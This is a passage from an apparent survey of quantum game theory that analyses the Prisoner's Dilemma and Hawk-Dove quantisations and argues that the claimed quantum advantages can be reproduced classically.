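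Phoenix and Khan propose starting with a quantum system, a measurement and the players' preferences over its results, and then studying all the games that different sets of moves produce. They call this "gaming the quantum", and it would replace the question of whether a quantum game is the right version of some classical game. Under this approach, the EWL and Marinatto–Weber games belong to one family, Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma, although some members of the family don't contain the classical Prisoner's Dilemma. Phoenix and Khan hope the approach will help with problems such as designing quantum circuits, where the quantum system itself is of interest.

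They agree with the critics on the disputed points. They write that players with a larger set of moves are not really playing the same game, even if the larger game contains the original. They also show that coins can simulate any quantum game with finitely many moves, as long as somebody can calculate the probabilities. Each player encodes a move in a few coins, and the payoff rule supplies the randomness. They expect genuinely quantum effects only where the payoffs depend on correlations across many rounds that violate a Bell inequality.

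Their paper on correlation gives a worked example, based on Marinatto and Weber's scheme. The qubits start in a state that gives 00 with probability 3/5 and 11 with probability 2/5. With the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the expected payoffs are:

| | Bob: leave | Bob: flip |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: leave | (2.2, 2.2) | (2, 3) |
| Alice: flip | (3, 2) | (1.8, 1.8) |

This is a game of Chicken. The players can get the same numbers without quantum objects by sending their moves over a noisy line that reverses both messages 40% of the time and neither message otherwise. Phoenix and Khan conclude that classical correlation alone turns one game into the other.

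Phoenix and Khan then let the players randomize over the noisy line and say that both should defect with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. This is wrong for most error rates. For instance, defection is still dominant when $\varepsilon<\tfrac13$. But mutual defection then gives each player a payoff of $1+2\varepsilon$, so the players do gain from the noise, as Phoenix and Khan claim.

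The example covers only flips, which produce no interference. For the EWL game, Phoenix and Khan need a more general "noise" whose probabilities depend on both players' moves, which amounts to having a judge calculate the outcome. Their classical models change the rules as much as the quantum gates do, so the change doesn't have to be quantum, as van Enk and Pike argued.

### The Hawk-Dove exchange

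In *Negating van Enk-Pike's assertion on quantum games* (2017), Vyas and Benjamin tried to refute this with a counterexample. They reported a random strategy for the quantum Hawk-Dove game with payoffs that players of the classical game could not obtain, and did the same for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Groisman (2018), in *When quantum games can be played classically*, examined the version for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The new strategy, R, amounts to Marinatto and Weber's scheme with the starting state $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt2$. Alice leaves her qubit alone with probability $p$ and Bob with probability $q$. Each player's expected payoff is

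$$\tfrac12\,(4-2pq+p+q),$$

which reaches its maximum of 2.5 when exactly one of them flips. Vyas and Benjamin added R as a fourth row and column to the table for C, D and Q, with 2.5 in every new cell.

Groisman objects that the enlarged table mixes two games. The entries for C, D and Q are calculated from a different starting state than those for R, and with the inverse gate, which is left out for R. A mixed strategy has to choose among the pure strategies of a single game. The payoff of 2.5 when both players use R also requires them to have agreed who will flip. Without such an agreement, both might flip, or neither, and each would then get 2.

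Groisman's table for the game without the inverse gate wrongly gives each player 2.5 when one uses C and the other uses Q. The correct payoff is 2, because Q changes only the phase, which has no effect without the inverse gate. The objection doesn't depend on this entry.

In 2021, Jabir T, Vyas and Benjamin published a revision, *Is the essence of a quantum game captured completely in the original classical game?* They now accept that the quantum game is a different game and that solving it doesn't solve the original. They still maintain that some of the quantum game's payoffs can't be obtained classically. In their revised strategy, which stays within the EWL protocol, a player chooses Q or the miracle move M with equal probability. If both players use it in Hawk-Dove, each averages 16.25, compared with 15 when two Doves meet.

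Classical players can get exactly the same. The payoffs are those of Ferraris and Umanità's Hawk-Dove game, so if both players independently choose Hawk with probability $h$, each averages

$$-25h^2+50h(1-h)+15(1-h)^2=15+20h-60h^2 .$$

At $h=\tfrac14$ this is 16.25, and at $h=\tfrac16$ it is about 16.67, which is more than the quantum strategy gives. The revised paper makes the same claim for a payoff of 2.69 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but classical players get that by each cooperating with probability 3/4. They can also get the 2.5 from the first version by each cooperating with probability about 0.63.

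Neither these classical mixtures nor the quantum one is an equilibrium. According to the paper's table, a player who switches from the random strategy to Q raises their average payoff from 16.25 to 23.75. The equilibrium is (Q,Q), which gives each player 15, the same as when both play Dove.

Jabir T and colleagues also misread van Enk and Pike, attributing to them the view that the quantum solution is already present in the original classical game. Van Enk and Pike argued that it belongs to a new classical game with an extra row and column, so a payoff missing from the original game would not refute their argument.

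They answer the correlation objection by suggesting that the referee should not reveal the entanglement to the players. But this conflicts with Eisert and colleagues' assumption that both players know exactly how the source, the instruments and the measurement work. A player who believes the qubits are unentangled has no reason to choose Q, which would then be just another way of cooperating.

Frackiewicz's contribution to the exchange, *Nonclassical rules in quantum games*, makes a stronger case that the three-by-three table is incomplete. The table has no row for phase-free rotations such as $E=(C+D)/\sqrt2$, which differ from a coin toss between C and D against some quantum moves, including the miracle move.

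In one example, the players have C, D and a third move, written here as $(C-X)/\sqrt2$. The three-by-three table for the Prisoner's Dilemma has an equilibrium in which Alice defects and Bob uses the third move, with payoffs of 4 for Alice and 1.5 for Bob. Against Bob's move, Alice also gets 4 from C or any random mix of C and D. But E gives her 5, because the amplitudes for CC cancel and the referee always records DC, so the equilibrium disappears once the phase-free rotations are available.

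So a table that lists only C, D and one added move can give the wrong equilibria for the quantum game. This is a fair correction to van Enk and Pike's claim that such a table completely captures the essence of the quantized game. It doesn't affect their conclusion about (Q,Q), which is an equilibrium against the whole two-parameter set. The game can also still be played classically, since a longer list of moves, or the judge with a telephone, would include E and its interference.

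### Cooperation with only the classical moves?

*Emergence of Strategic Equilibria from Transverse Field Ising Hamiltonian Dynamics* (Thomas and Balakrishnan, 2026) seems to avoid the objection about extra moves. Thomas and Balakrishnan derive their entangling gate from the Ising model, a standard model of interacting spins in a magnetic field. Each player can only leave their qubit alone (C) or flip it (D). As the product $Jt$ of interaction strength and time increases, (C,C) replaces (D,D) as the equilibrium. (This $J$ is a number, unrelated to the gate $J$ of the EWL protocol.) Thomas and Balakrishnan attribute the change solely to entanglement and stress that they altered neither the payoff table nor the available strategies.

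If the EWL embedding condition held, this would be impossible, because players limited to C and D would face the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper's own payoffs show that the condition fails:

| | $Jt=0$ | $Jt=\pi/4$ | $Jt=\pi/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Alice cooperates, Bob defects | (0, 5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (5, 0) |
| Both defect | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

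At $Jt=\pi/2$, a player who defects alone gets 0 and the cooperator gets 5. Defecting no longer benefits a player because the referee gives the reward for it to the other player.

Entanglement between the players' qubits plays no part in this. The game starts from $|00\rangle$, and the paper's simplified form of the gate leaves that state unchanged, so the players receive two unentangled qubits. Thomas and Balakrishnan calculate that the gate creates entanglement, but for a different starting state, an equal superposition of all four outcomes. In the game, only the inverse gate, applied after the players have moved, has an effect. If exactly one player has flipped, it exchanges their records with probability $\sin^2(Jt)$, which a classical referee could also do with a biased coin.

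A player who defects against a cooperator expects $5\cos^2(Jt)$, so (C,C) becomes an equilibrium once $\sin^2(Jt)\ge\tfrac25$, at $Jt\approx0.685$. Thomas and Balakrishnan place the transition later, in the range from $\pi/4$ to $\pi/2$ where the gate can produce maximal entanglement.

The threshold of 2/5 and the payoffs are the same as those for (Q,Q) in the two-parameter EWL game. If EWL players can choose only Q or D, the referee records Q as C and D as D, but swaps the two players' records with probability $\sin^2\gamma$ when their moves differ. The Ising game has the same table when $\gamma=Jt$ and Q is renamed C.
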